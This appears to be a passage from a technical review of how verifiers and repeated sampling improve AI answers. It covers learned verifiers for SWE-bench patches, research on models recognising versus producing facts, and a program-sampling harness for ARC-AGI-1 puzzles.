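Iyengar measured how well a learned verifier distinguishes correct patches from wrong ones on SWE-bench Verified, using attempts released by R2E-Gym, a project that generates many patches for each issue and selects among them with learned verifiers or generated tests. The metric was AUC, the probability that the verifier scores a random correct patch above a random wrong one. Random scoring would give 0.5 and a perfect verifier 1.

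The verifier's AUC was 0.79 across all issues and 0.75 among patches for the same issue. The verifier tended to give higher scores to every patch for an easy issue, and an issue's average score had a correlation of 0.59 with how often the agent solved it. This tendency raises the AUC across all issues but doesn't help choose between two patches for the same issue, so 0.75 is the relevant figure for that choice.

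A verifier with an AUC of 0.75 is useful but unreliable for choosing among patches. If an agent writes eight patches for an issue, only one is correct, and the scores of correct and wrong patches follow bell curves of equal width, the correct patch gets the highest score about 37% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random choice. The other 63% of the time, the system submits a wrong patch even though the agent has written a correct one.

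Checking each step of an agent's work does not easily solve this problem. The *SWE-VERIFIER* agent did best when its verifier rarely intervened, much as the distilled models did best with long blocks. In both settings, an early step is a weak predictor of whether the attempt will succeed.

### Factual questions

A short factual answer, such as the final score of a basketball game, has no chain of reasoning for a PRM to check. The system can only check whether the answer is true. Language models are often better at this than at producing the answer, and repeated sampling depends on that difference.

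Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied how this gap arises. They fine-tuned eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on 150 invented facts, for example that a substance named Hoibalbali cures a disease named Blue Striped Axzazari. The models learned to recognise a fact as true before they could produce it. When training continued on unrelated facts, they quickly lost the ability to produce the old ones but kept much of the ability to recognise them.

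A model with too little exposure to a fact can neither produce nor recognise it. With more exposure, it can recognise the fact but not reliably produce it, and with enough, it can do both. Repeated sampling can help only in the middle case, and only if the right answer appears among the samples.

Repeated sampling often does not help outside mathematics, because the model may lack a fact that the answer requires. A model that has never encountered the drug name Hoibalbali has practically no chance of writing it, even in a thousand attempts. In mathematics, the information needed for an answer is usually in the problem or in widely known methods, so another attempt may combine it correctly.

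When the possible answers are few enough to guess, the hard part is recognizing the right one. Davidson and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 about basketball games from around 2013. It gave the right score half of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time when asked to confirm it, and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If a small model guessed the right score once in 200 attempts, a verifier with those error rates would raise the chance that an accepted guess was right from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 31. The system's accuracy therefore could not exceed about 3%, however many guesses it made. Asking GPT 5.4 directly would give the right score far more often.

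The study did not test best-of-N, and the researchers supplied the wrong answers it used. A model may be worse at rejecting wrong answers it generated itself.

Small models are also worse at verifying facts. In the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families, the smaller versions largely kept the ability to accept true statements but lost more of the ability to reject false ones. That raises the false positive rate, which sets the precision ceiling. More reasoning left answer accuracy about the same and made the GPT models more likely to accept both true and false statements.

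Facts that change cause another problem. After Davidson and colleagues trained models on a new answer to an old question, the models produced the new answer but still confirmed the old one. A verifier that confirms both answers cannot tell which is current.

A model's size limits how much it can memorize, so no training recipe will fit everything into a small model. The obvious remedy is to look facts up, but the system still has to judge which retrieved passages are reliable.

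### Abstract puzzles

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. If a model writes its rule as a program, a computer can test the program by running it on each example and comparing the result with the correct grid.

Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, built a system around this check. Five copies of a model first describe the patterns they find in the examples. Five more read these descriptions and each write a program. The system ranks the programs by how many examples they reproduce, merges those that give the same answer for the new grid, and submits the top two answers. The model was DeepSeek V3.2 with its reasoning mode turned off. Because this is a large model, the study provides evidence about sampling and selection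 but not about small generators.

| Method | Answers allowed | Puzzles solved | Price per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 1 | 15.50% | $0.002 |
| Written reasoning, then an answer | 1 | 30.00% | $0.004 |
| Five explorers, five programs | 2 | 57.50% | $0.25 |
| The same, with renewed exploration | 2 | 67.25% | $0.62 |

Writing more programs from the same findings soon added little. The second program brought the largest gain, and each one after the third added less than a percentage point. Adding explorers helped more. With one explorer, the system solved at most 45.5% of the puzzles, even with five programs, but with two explorers it reached 52.75%.

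The reason was a shortage of correct programs, not poor selection. The two submitted answers achieved about 95% of what a perfect selector could have with the five programs. For most puzzles, either nearly all of the programs were right or none were. But a selector has few chances to go wrong with five candidates, so the result might not hold with hundreds.

This led Moghe and Chin to change how the system produced candidates. In the last version in the table, a model whose program keeps failing can trigger a new round of exploration, with notes on which ideas have already failed. This raised the score by almost 10 points. The share of individual programs that were correct rose by the same amount, from 46.4% to 56.2%, which confirms that the gain came from better candidates.

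The examples are still an imperfect verifier. In one puzzle, an arithmetic rule and a geometric rule both reproduced every example, but only the geometric one was right for the new grid. Four of the five programs used the arithmetic rule. Merging their identical answers left one of the two places for the correct program, which a majority vote would have discarded.

Very small models can do surprisingly well on these puzzles, but only with special training. According to Moghe and Chin, the Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million parameters, solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 after training on puzzles of this kind. A later analysis attributed about 10 of those percentage points to running the model on 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle. It also found that accuracy fell to zero without labels identifying each puzzle, so most of the performance came from what the model had learned about this benchmark.
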